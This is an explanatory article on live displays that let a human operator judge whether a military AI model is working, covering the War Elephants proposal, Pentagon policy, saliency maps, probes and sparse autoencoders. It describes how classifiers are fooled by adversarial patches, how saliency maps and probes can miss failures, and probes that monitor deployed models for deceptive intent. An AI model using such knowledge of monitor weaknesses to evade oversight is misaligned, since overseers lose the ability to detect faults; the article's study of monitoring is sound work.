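# Real-Time Displays for Judging Whether a Military AI System Is Working as Intended

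## Why someone would watch the AI itself, and what they would look for

Armed forces are building AI models into drones, missiles and command systems, where the models pick out objects in camera images, steer vehicles or rank possible targets. Such a model can fail, for example by labeling a bus as a tank, while the motors, radio link and everything else around it keep working. Some researchers therefore propose that a person watch the model itself during a mission, on a display of how it is reacting, and replace, override or shut it down when it stops behaving as intended. This person, the AI operator, is separate from the warfighter, who is the soldier, pilot or commander using the system to carry out the mission.

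Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose this division of labour for combat systems in *War Elephants*. Feldman and Dant were affiliated with ASRC Federal, a US government contractor, and Dreany with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, but the paper carries a disclaimer that the views are their own and not official policy.

### What goes on inside a model

Most of the models in question are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the label "truck" and a score. The calculations come in layers, and each layer contains many units. A unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum:

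$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$ values are the incoming numbers, the $w$ values are the weights, $b$ is a constant offset and $f$ is the function. The result, $a$, is the unit's activation, and it becomes one of the inputs to the next layer.

During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In the field, the weights normally stay fixed while the activations change with every new image or sensor reading, which makes activations a natural choice for a live display. But they are hard to interpret, because a large network has a great many of them and no engineer chose what each should represent.

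Someone would watch the AI itself because its training covers only some of the inputs it will receive. When an input is unlike the training examples, or out-of-distribution, the network still produces an answer in the same format as its good answers. Feldman and Dant's 2024 paper gives an ancient parallel. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the townspeople covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his war elephants, which panicked and fled. Antigonus afterwards housed pigs among his elephants, which amounts to adding the missing examples to the training set. Similarly, an image classifier that does well on curated photographs struggles with blurred, dark or cluttered ones.

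An enemy can also create the mismatch on purpose. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, cited a printed picture that a person can wear to fool an image classifier. They added that military developers who start from a public model inherit its weaknesses. Adapting such a model to a new task changes only a small part of the network, so an enemy can download the original, look for inputs it gets wrong, and expect some of them to work on the military version.

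### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it uses force. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system runs the whole cycle unsupervised.

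The Pentagon defines its own terms in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An "operator-supervised" weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and treats "on the loop" as closest to operator-supervised.

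Engineering alone does not determine which label fits. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but an operator still had to approve or abort each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. By contrast, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to strike), as autonomous. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

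A live display of the model matters most to a person on the loop, who supervises the weapon but doesn't approve each shot. Approving every shot would give them a separate chance to catch each mistake. Instead, they have to notice, often quickly, that they need to intervene, and the weapon's ordinary outputs may not show this.

### Why a good record is not enough

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is how far the system does what it should under given conditions. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, so that people rely on the system where it is right and refuse it where it is wrong.

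In their 2019 paper, Feldman and colleagues argued that continuous interaction gradually builds trust, until users hand responsibility to the system without deciding to and turn their attention elsewhere. They cited the Patriot air-defence missile in Iraq, where such trust contributed to attacks on friendly forces. They advised designers to assume that once users start handing over responsibility, they hand over all of it.

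In one worked example, a large, slow aircraft identifies itself as civilian while on what looks like a hostile approach. The enemy is known to fake such signals, and there is little time to decide. The system could declare the aircraft hostile and offer a missile lock, declare it friendly and open a radio channel to warn it, rank several options, or simply display the raw data. Ranking the options can reduce the user to approving the system's choice, even though it seems to preserve human judgement best. If the correct option is at the top of the list often enough, the user starts picking the top entry without reading the rest, and this happens faster under time pressure.

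Feldman and colleagues ran no experiment on this, but the argument is convincing. A run of successes raises users' trust in a system even when current conditions differ from those in which it succeeded. Users lack evidence, separate from the model's recommendation, about whether the model is trustworthy at that moment. A display of the model is supposed to supply that evidence. But users could come to trust the display in the same way, since an operator whose screen has looked normal for a hundred missions has little reason to keep studying it.

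### A handler for the model

*War Elephants* takes its title from its main analogy. It credits Pyrrhus of Epirus, who fought the Romans, with dividing the work on an elephant's back between a handler, called the mahout, who controlled the animal, and soldiers in a tower, who fought. The AI operator is like the mahout, keeping the model on its task but not fighting, which leaves the warfighter free for planning and tactics.

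Feldman and colleagues contrast two arrangements. In the one they call brittle, a single warfighter supervises three weapons that all run copies of the same model. An enemy who finds one way to fool the model has defeated all three. The warfighter cannot change how the model behaves, so has to fall back on other, possibly riskier, means of attack.

The alternative is to keep a set of models ready, with different designs or different training data, and have a group of AI operators with varied backgrounds choose which of them each weapon uses. Ideally several would run at once. When models built in different ways disagree about the same scene, the disagreement is a warning that the operator can notice without seeing inside any model, though the paper doesn't develop this practical advantage. If no model is fit for the conditions, the operator turns the AI off or hands over to a simpler fallback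 controller that follows fixed rules.

Radio links fail in war, often because an enemy jams them, so the proposal includes AI proxies, which are additional AI systems near the fighting that learn from the human operators. The proposal borrows this idea from "shadow driving" in the self-driving car industry, where software trains alongside a human driver. While the link works, the proxy watches the operators and may alert them to behaviour that seems inconsistent with the rules of engagement. When the link fails, the proxy takes over supervision of the battlefield AI. Feldman and colleagues accept that proxies can also drift from their task, so they add conventional rule-based software as a last safeguard. It would take over depending on how the system has performed and how long it has run without human supervision, and it might withdraw the weapon altogether.

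The proxies seem to be the weakest part of the design. A proxy learns from what operators did in past situations, but it would take over when communications have failed, which is also when an enemy is most likely to be trying something new. The fixed rules limit the damage only if someone has chosen sensible triggers for them, and the paper gives no values for those triggers.

Another problem is that Feldman and colleagues make the AI operator accountable for judging both the effectiveness and the proportionality of the models in use. In the law of war, proportionality means weighing the civilian harm that an attack may cause against its expected military advantage. Activations do not contain this weighing, so the operator would also need to know about the target and the mission, and the warfighter has most of that knowledge.

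The writers describe this as a tight partnership and contrast it with designs in which a human "sits on the loop" waiting for errors. By the usual definitions, though, a person who monitors a model and can override it is on the loop. The label matters because a person on the loop can be expected to face particular difficulties, including long stretches of watching for rare failures.

### Three pictures and one criterion

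*War Elephants* illustrates the operator's screen with three existing images. The first shows activations in the layers of GPT, a family of text-generating networks. The second shows activation factors, a small number of patterns that summarize many activations, for the same kind of network. The third shows saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affected the model's output.

None of the three examples in the figure came from a weapon. The GPT images are from Jay Alammar's published work explaining language models. The saliency maps are from Hayes and Henderson's research on networks that predict which parts of a scene draw attention. A map of where viewers are likely to look is different from a map of what drove a targeting model's decision, though both may appear as bright patches over a photograph. So the figure illustrates the kind of screen the writers have in mind,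 but it is far from a design for one.

Feldman and colleagues say that a good model behaves in ways that are complex, "not overly simple and not chaotic", which gives the operator one intuitive criterion to check on the display. A model that returns the same label whatever the camera sees is too simple, and something has probably broken. A model whose answer flips between two nearly identical frames is close to chaotic and should not be used for aiming. Healthy behaviour ought to lie between these extremes, changing with the scene and staying steady when the scene does.

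An operator could not apply this idea as it stands. Feldman and colleagues do not specify whether "behaves" refers to the activations, the model's outputs or the vehicle's movements, and a model might look orderly on one of these and erratic on another. They do not define a measure of complexity or the limits of the acceptable range. The right amount of complexity must also depend on the task, because a model watching an empty sky should be doing something very simple.

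Complex behaviour can also be wrong. A drone might follow a decoy through a long series of varied and well-judged manoeuvres. The criterion might help detect models that have broken down, but it is not obvious how it would detect models that act skilfully on a mistake. Feldman and colleagues expect that when several models do the same task, "one may clearly be best", but they give the operator no rule for telling which.

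The paper is conceptual. It presents a role and a hypothesis about what the person in that role could see. Both need testing, because the paper does not report building a system or running experiments with operators, models or displays.

### From hindsight to live monitoring

The preference for complexity goes back to the 2019 paper, in which Feldman and colleagues placed military AI on a range from resilient and flexible to simplistic and brittle. A resilient system copes when many things on the battlefield vary at once, while a simplistic one has weaknesses that an opposing AI can find and exploit. They wanted users to be able to adjust a system and check the result, and the system to indicate when its confidence was low. They also warned against relying on a single "best" model, since everyone who studies it learns where it fails.

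The paper contains early forms of two of the later proposals. It describes "mentors", known individuals who train a system for a particular deployment, so that users can trace its rankings back to a person. The AI proxies of 2024 learn from people in much the same way. The paper also describes the Aegis naval combat system, for which a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares packages of automated behaviour before each deployment that the captain can then activate. The switchable models resemble those packages, but are chosen during battle.

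In the earlier paper, however, Feldman, Dant and Massey were much gloomier about the human role, which they expected to shrink in stages unless a treaty prevented it. As systems got better at winning without them, people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and do most of their work offline, in training and simulation. Later they would only set the time and place within which a system could act, and then release it. Finally, they would do forensic analysis after the fighting had stopped.

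The writers based their argument on the speed of combat between matched AI systems, which they compared to unarmed fighting. Such a fight has a phase of assessment, when the opponents size each other up, and a phase of strikes and counterstrikes too fast for reflection. They argued that humans might contribute to assessment for a time, but would only slow their own side down in the fast phase. They concluded that most, if not all, lethal interactions could be analyzed only in hindsight, and called for detailed recordings of inputs, the alternatives a system considered and the actions it selected. They did not welcome this prospect, and ended by suggesting that regulation and prohibition might be the better answer.

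The 2019 paper recommends the activation atlas, a visual map of a network's interior that can show where concepts conflict, for investigations after the event. By 2024, Feldman and Dant had moved similar displays into the engagement itself, but they did not explain what had made such displays readable quickly enough to use then.

The two papers are compatible if the AI operator described in 2024 watches for patterns in a model's behaviour rather than judging individual shots. A pattern may take seconds or minutes to form even when each decision takes milliseconds, so a human could plausibly keep up. But some harm may occur before the pattern is visible, so the value of the display depends on how early the signs of failure appear.

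### What the Pentagon requires of an operator's screen

US Directive 3000.09 says the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by making clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The interface must also give transparent feedback on system status and provide clear procedures for turning system functions on and off. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials check these points again before the weapon enters service, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

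These rules do not create the role of AI operator. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, whom *War Elephants* would call the warfighter. Its glossary does not define "system status", so a panel that showed whether the weapon was searching, tracking or firing, but nothing about the model's activations, would seem to meet the requirement.

Two other provisions come closer to calling for someone to watch the model. The Department of Defense requires AI capabilities to be "governable", meaning that its personnel can detect and avoid unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Before it fields a weapon that needs senior review, the department must also have a process for monitoring changes in the environment, the data inputs or the pattern of use that could contribute to failures. Both depend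 on some way of noticing that a model is operating in unfamiliar conditions. The directive does not specify how to do this, and it does not cover AI systems other than weapon systems.

Officials and analysts disagree about how much human involvement the directive requires. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) concluded that the directive does not require this. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a person can do so by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The directive also defines autonomous weapons and sets out a procedure for approving them, which supports the Congressional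 Research Service's reading.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires it to review the directive every year. The directive was not revised in 2025, since Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) dates the last update to January 2023. Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unconfirmed, so the requirements above are those of the 2023 text.

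Whatever the new version contains, the memorandum brings official language closer to the *War Elephants* proposal. The White House wants military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It also directs agencies to prioritize research on technologies that make this possible. The memorandum also bars any company from having the power to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An AI operator employed by the model's supplier would therefore need clear government authority to shut the model down.

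Written policy may not match practice. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's October 2026 report on Pentagon weapons and projects with AI capabilities. Officials acknowledged that these do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

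## Displays of what happens inside the model

Feldman and colleagues argue that to know whether the AI is working, an operator may need displays of saliency and factors much more than conventional ones. In *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Chatzimparmpas (2025) sorted 542 papers that introduced visualizations meant to increase trust in AI models. Of these, 363 dealt with a model's output and only 156 with its inner processing, though an AI operator's screen would draw mainly on the 156. Of all 542 papers, 196 included no evaluation.

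### Word rankings from layer to layer

The first image in the *War Elephants* figure is captioned "GPT Layer Activations". It comes from Alammar's *Finding the Words to Say* (2021), whose pictures show how highly the model ranks a word at each layer, as computed from its activations.

GPT models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each layer passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large table with a row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Alammar's software, Ecco, applies the same table after every layer, as if the model had stopped there:

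$$s^{(l)} = W h^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $W$ is the table and $s^{(l)}$ is the list of scores. Ecco sorts the scores and records the rank of the token the model eventually generated. On screen, each column stands for a generated token and each row for a layer. Darker cells mark higher ranks.

Alammar gave a six-layer model a string of repeated 1s. After the first layer, "1" ranked 31st among more than 50,000 tokens. It rose to 7th, then 5th, and ranked first from the fourth layer on. The last layer cut its probability from nearly 100% to about 60% and gave 18% to "2", which would also make sense if the model were counting.

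In another example, a larger model continued an alphabetical list of European Union countries and included Chile. The display showed that Chile ranked 43rd, while every correct country ranked in the top three. The software picks tokens partly at random and had picked an unlikely one, so Alammar blamed the picking method rather than the model. That distinction could help an operator, because replacing the model would not have fixed the error.

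But this display can suggest a problem when the model is working correctly. When a small model had to choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", its first five layers all ranked "is" higher, and only the last layer ranked "are" higher. An operator who treated disagreement between layers as a warning would have interrupted a correct answer. The display can also miss an error, since a model that settles early and firmly on a wrong word produces the same dark column as one that settles on the right word. The early rows are the least reliable, because training fits the table to the last hidden state only.

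Producing the full grid takes a lot of computation. GPT2-XL, one of the models in the article, has 48 layers, a hidden state of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Scoring the whole vocabulary once takes about 80 million multiplications, so scoring it after each of the other 47 layers takes about 3.8 billion, compared with about 1.5 billion to generate the token. Following only two candidate words, as in the "is" and "are" example, takes almost no extra computation.

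The method doesn't transfer directly to a model that processes camera images. Every hidden state in a GPT model has the same length, so one table fits all the layers, but the layers of many image networks differ in shape. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes an alternative that lays a grid over the photograph and fills each cell with a picture of what the network detected there, drawn larger where the activation was stronger. Early layers detect edges, and later ones detect shapes and parts of objects. The grid could show an operator that the network had detected wheels, but not how it got from wheels to the label "truck".

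### Units that fire together

The second image shows activation factors. Large language models can have billions of units. Most are inactive at any moment and many duplicate each other, so reading them one by one is often unhelpful, as Ecco's documentation page *NMF* explains.

Alammar (2021), in *Ecco*, therefore groups units that tend to fire together. The software records the activation of every unit for every token and arranges the numbers in a table $A$, with a row for each unit and a column for each token. It then looks for two much smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

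$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

In this formula, $W$ lists how strongly each unit belongs to each factor, and $H$ lists how active each factor is at each token. The method, called non-negative matrix factorization, starts from a guess for both tables and adjusts them to shrink the difference between $A$ and $WH$. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so factors can only add to one another, which makes each one easier to read as a group of units.

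Alammar's illustration reduces 18,432 rows of activations to ten factors. The screen shows each factor as a small line graph, and pointing at a graph highlights the words where that factor was active. For a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, one factor in the first layer followed the pronouns. Others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, regardless of the words. A drone's model might have a factor that rises as the flight goes on, which an operator would notice even though it had no significance.

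Ecco records the activations first and factorizes them afterwards, which is fine for research. In a live version, engineers would presumably fix $W$ beforehand, using recordings of normal operation, and solve only for the ten numbers in $H$ at each frame, which takes little computation. But fixed factors can describe only activity that resembles those recordings. When something new happens, the calculation fits it to the old factors or leaves it in the remainder, $A - WH$. The size of the remainder might be the most useful line on the screen for an operator worried about unfamiliar inputs, but Alammar's display shows only the factors.

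The factors also have no names, and a person inferred the label "pronouns" from the graph. Alammar recommends using such pictures to build intuitions and then form hypotheses that researchers can test. *War Elephants* would have an operator act on them during combat, a far more demanding use.

Another way to condense activations is to plot each hidden state as a point on a two-dimensional chart. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo did this for GPT-2 and LLaMa models in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* and found that the outputs of two types of component formed clearly separate groups across the middle layers. This separation is interesting to people who study these networks, but it would probably look much the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

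### Maps of where people look

The third image shows gaze-prediction maps from Hayes and Henderson's *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* (2021). Vision scientists call these saliency maps too. The maps come from deep saliency models, which start with a network trained to recognize objects and add layers trained on records of where people's eyes rested.

Hayes and Henderson tested three such models against the eye movements of 100 people, who viewed 100 scenes while memorizing them or judging their attractiveness. A statistical model given the map values and the distance from the centre of the image could distinguish places people had looked at from places they hadn't about 81–83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The maps tended to be bright where people had rated the scene as meaningful and where colour, brightness or orientation contrasted strongly. But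 in two of the three models, closeness to the centre had a larger coefficient than meaning (0.38 against 0.33, and 0.31 against 0.28). A bright patch in the middle of the frame may therefore reflect little more than people's habit of looking there.

The gaze map's calculation does not use the targeting model. The map would stay the same if an engineer replaced that model with a random number generator, so it cannot help an operator decide whether the AI is working. The shared name may explain why the figure includes it.

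The software could still use a gaze map for comparison, drawing it beside a map of what influenced the classifier and flagging frames where the two differ widely. This would require running a second network on every frame, and the flag would be hard to interpret because details that people ignore may help the classifier.

### Maps of what moved the output

*War Elephants* needs saliency maps, also called attribution maps, of the classifier itself. In the standard example, which Alammar gives, a network labels a photograph "husky", and the map can show whether the dog or the snow behind it led to the label.

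The simplest method asks how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. For the score $y_c$ of label $c$ and pixel $x_i$, this is the gradient:

$$S_i = \left| \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input. Ecco uses it for text, where each token is represented as a list of numbers, and condenses the result into one value per token. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the network after the usual forward pass. The backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so drawing the map roughly triples the computation per frame.

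Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works with larger regions. It reads the last layers of an image network that still keep track of position. There the network holds a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where one pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight for it, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

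$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM is quick because the backward pass covers only the end of the network, and researchers have also used it to build trust scores for single outputs. Its weakness is low resolution. A common type of network reduces a picture 224 pixels wide to a seven-by-seven grid of cells, so a distant vehicle may be smaller than one cell.

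Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For images, the "players" are regions of the picture and the payoff is the score. The method adds the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when region $i$ arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

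$N$ is the set of all $n$ regions, $S$ is a group of regions already present, and $v(S)$ is the score when only that group is visible.

A toy tank detector shows how the three methods can differ. Suppose it has one feature map for gun barrels and one for tracks. It adds the two signals, but the score cannot exceed 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; \text{barrel} + \text{tracks})$$

The barrel is in the left half of the picture and the tracks are in the right half. When the tank is far away, the barrel signal is 0.6 and the track signal is 0.2. As the tank comes closer, the signals rise to 0.9 and 0.7.

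| | Score | Gradient × signal (barrel, tracks) | Grad-CAM (left, right) | Shapley values (barrel, tracks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank far away | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| Tank close | 1.0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |

When the tank is far away, a small rise in either signal raises the score by the same amount, so both gradients are 1 and the methods agree. When the tank is close, the signals add up to 1.6, but the score is capped at 1. A small change in either signal no longer affects the score, so both gradients are zero and the two gradient-based maps go blank. The Shapley calculation still works. If the barrel is counted first, it adds 0.9 and the tracks add the remaining 0.1. If the tracks are counted first, they add 0.7 and the barrel adds 0.3. The averages are 0.6 for the barrel and 0.4 for the tracks.

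The operator's map would therefore go dark when the evidence was strongest. Grad-CAM normally avoids one common ceiling by using the score before the network converts it into a probability, but signals can reach similar limits deeper inside a network.

Shapley values avoid this problem but require far more computation. An exact calculation for 16 regions needs the network's score for all 65,536 combinations of hidden and visible regions, which means about two million runs per second for video at 30 frames per second. Software can instead sample some of the orders in which regions are added, but sampling adds noise that can make the map flicker, and an operator could mistake the flicker for erratic behavior by the model. Designers also have to choose how the software hides a region. If it paints the region grey, the network receives pictures unlike any in its training, and the values partly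 reflect how it reacts to grey squares.

All three methods show which parts of an image influenced the network's answer, but not how the network interpreted them. They can reveal a classifier that relies on the snow rather than the dog. But if a classifier relies on the pixels showing a bus and labels it a tank, the map will have a bright patch on the bus, just as it should for a correct answer. For a targeting system, this second kind of mistake may well be more dangerous.

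### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and redrew the maps at each step. A network with random weights cannot classify anything, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

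Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Randomizing the higher layers changed very little in the sharper maps produced by guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without any training. This would be a serious fault in a monitoring display, because the screen would keep showing a crisp outline of the vehicle after the model had stopped working.

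Later researchers found problems with the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of images distorts the results, and used simple tasks to show that some of the failures may be due more to the task than to the method. In 2023 Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomizing the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. Strong signals from those earlier layers are still likely to influence the output, so an accurate map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score very well on the test.

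An engineer should therefore be suspicious of any map that randomization leaves unchanged, but a map that does change may still be useless. More broadly, nobody has a correct map to compare with. A project page for MIT's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, part of a programme funded by the US Air Force, calls current explanation techniques generally untrustworthy.

### Probes

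A saliency map leaves the operator to interpret a picture. A probe answers one question chosen in advance, such as whether the model is dealing with an unfamiliar scene. It is a small classifier that takes the activations of the large model as its input. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

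Here $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ is the list of the probe's weights. To train the probe, engineers collect many examples for which they know the answer, record the activations, and adjust $\theta$ until $p$ is high when the answer is yes and low when it is no. Training the probe doesn't change the large model. The screen can show the result simply as a bar or a percentage.

Probes require very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations they read. For a model whose layers pass on 5,120 numbers, each reading takes 5,120 multiplications, while the model performs billions.

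A probe can learn the answers by itself, without using anything the model has computed. Alammar controlled for this in a test on BERT, a language model, by comparing two probes. One learned to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and the other learned tags assigned to words at random. Given only the raw word codes that enter the network, the first probe was right 87.6% of the time, but the probe for random tags scored only about 6 points lower, so most of the success came from memorizing words. In the ninth of the model's twelve layers, the gap was 37 points, which is much better evidence that the activations contained grammatical information.

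Anyone building a probe for an AI operator should run the same control. They would also need labelled examples of the model failing in battlefield conditions, and such examples are scarce, especially for tricks an enemy has not yet used.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

The best worked example of a live internal display is TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows what a chatbot has inferred about the person typing. A team led by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg at Harvard built it. According to Weaver's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), the idea came from a conversation in Portuguese in which ChatGPT advised Viégas to wear a suit to a work event and addressed her as a man.

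In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model whose weights are public. They had no suitable collection of real conversations, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of each type. They ended each one with "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations at the last word. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time.

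The dashboard sits beside the chat window and updates during the conversation. It shows the most likely value for each attribute with a percentage, or "unknown" at the start. Users can also set an attribute by hand. The software then adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers to the activations in ten of the model's layers, which pushes the model towards treating the user as, for example, a man.

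This control also tests whether the probes found something the model uses. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, pushed the model in opposite directions and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which kind of user. GPT-4 matched them correctly in 93–100% of cases. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had earlier offered some.

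These results came from a second set of probes, trained at a different point in the conversation. The original probes read the attributes slightly better but steered the model less well, succeeding in 80–93% of cases. A probe that gives an operator accurate readings therefore won't necessarily be good for correcting the model.

Nineteen people then tried the system. Each asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard for another and the dashboard with controls for the third. After six turns, the readings matched the participants' descriptions of themselves 78% of the time on average, compared with 94–98% on artificial conversations. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

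These probes lost a good part of their accuracy when they went from invented conversations to real ones about everyday subjects. A probe trained in simulation and then used in a war would face a much larger change.

A wrong reading could still be informative, though. One man found that the dashboard identified him as a woman, and the chatbot was indeed suggesting dresses. The probe had his gender wrong but correctly showed how the model was treating him, which matters more to an operator. Nearly half the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One changed his status to low, and the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three found that the chatbot gave fuller answers when they set the gender to male.

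Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it modelled them, and discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust. This looks like a step towards calibrated trust, although accuracy about the user is a doubtful guide to accuracy about travel or exercise. The participants could also check the dashboard only because they knew their own age and gender, and an AI operator has no comparable knowledge for checking a model's interpretation of a distant vehicle.

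Participants liked the system and rated their wish to see what the chatbot had inferred about them at 6.1 out of 7, although five found it uncomfortable to look at. The study did not measure whether the dashboard helped anyone make a better decision or spot a fault sooner. The participants were mostly students and researchers, and had plenty of time. At a later workshop that Weaver describes, experts worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that simple interfaces can hide the complexity beneath them.

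### Sparse-autoencoder features

A probe finds only what its makers trained it to look for. A sparse autoencoder tries to list what is in the activations without being told in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

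Training reduces two things together, the error in the rebuilt activations and the total size of the features:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The second term forces the network to describe each input with few features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognizable thing. They, or another AI model, name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A display could list the currently active features, such as "vehicle" or "smoke", with a bar for each.

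Running the autoencoder takes more computation than running a probe but is still practical. If each layer of a model outputs 5,120 numbers per token and the autoencoder has 16 times as many features, computing those features for one layer takes about 420 million multiplications per token, or about 3% of the work of running a model with 13 billion weights.

The main weakness is that a feature's name can be wrong. A feature called "vehicle" may respond to something that merely accompanied vehicles in the examples, and an operator reading the name on a screen could not tell. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so the display is missing whatever it leaves out. As with Alammar's factors, the signs of an unfamiliar situation may be mostly in the missing part.

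Companies have begun to use these features for narrow tasks. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), on safety monitoring for language models, cites a report by the interpretability company Goodfire on its work with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. In that work, a probe takes the features as input, so nobody has to watch them, and this largely avoids the problem of names.

### Probes on models in service

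Probes started as a research tool for finding what information a network contains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned them into monitors for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, which probes often detect earlier and with less computation than software that reads the text. By September 2026, probes were monitoring deployed models for misuse, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Live monitoring of a model's interior was only a proposal in *War Elephants* (2024). It is now ordinary practice for some commercial language models, though mostly as an automatic alarm rather than a display that someone watches.

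Running a probe on a live service is harder than in a laboratory because the service combines many users' requests in each pass through the model. The mixture changes at every step, so the software has to track which activations belong to which request. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a system that does this and can run a probe in two ways. An inline probe runs as part of the process that generates the answer and can stop it. An asynchronous probe takes its readings from a separate queue, so it can observe but cannot delay or stop the answer.

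The engineer also has to decide what happens if an inline probe takes too long or crashes. The system can fail open, which lets the model keep running unmonitored, or fail closed, which stops it. Stopping a chatbot means a user loses one answer, but stopping a weapon's model in mid-flight could be dangerous, and letting it continue could be worse. An AI operator's display would need to show clearly that a probe had stopped working, because a frozen bar can look like a steady reading.

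Small differences in arithmetic could also cause trouble. The same model gives slightly different activations depending on how many requests it handles together and how precisely the hardware stores numbers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained 768 probes and checked each under different settings. For a fixed input, probes that read the prompt could move safely between settings. This is encouraging for a military that develops a probe on large computers and runs it on a small one in a drone, although the experiments covered language models.

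Changing the model is a bigger problem because a probe's weights fit the activations of only one model, and *War Elephants* relies on operators who swap models during battle. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes describing each activation by how it compares with a set of reference points, or anchors, instead of by its raw numbers. If two models place an input in a similar position relative to their anchors, one probe might work for both.

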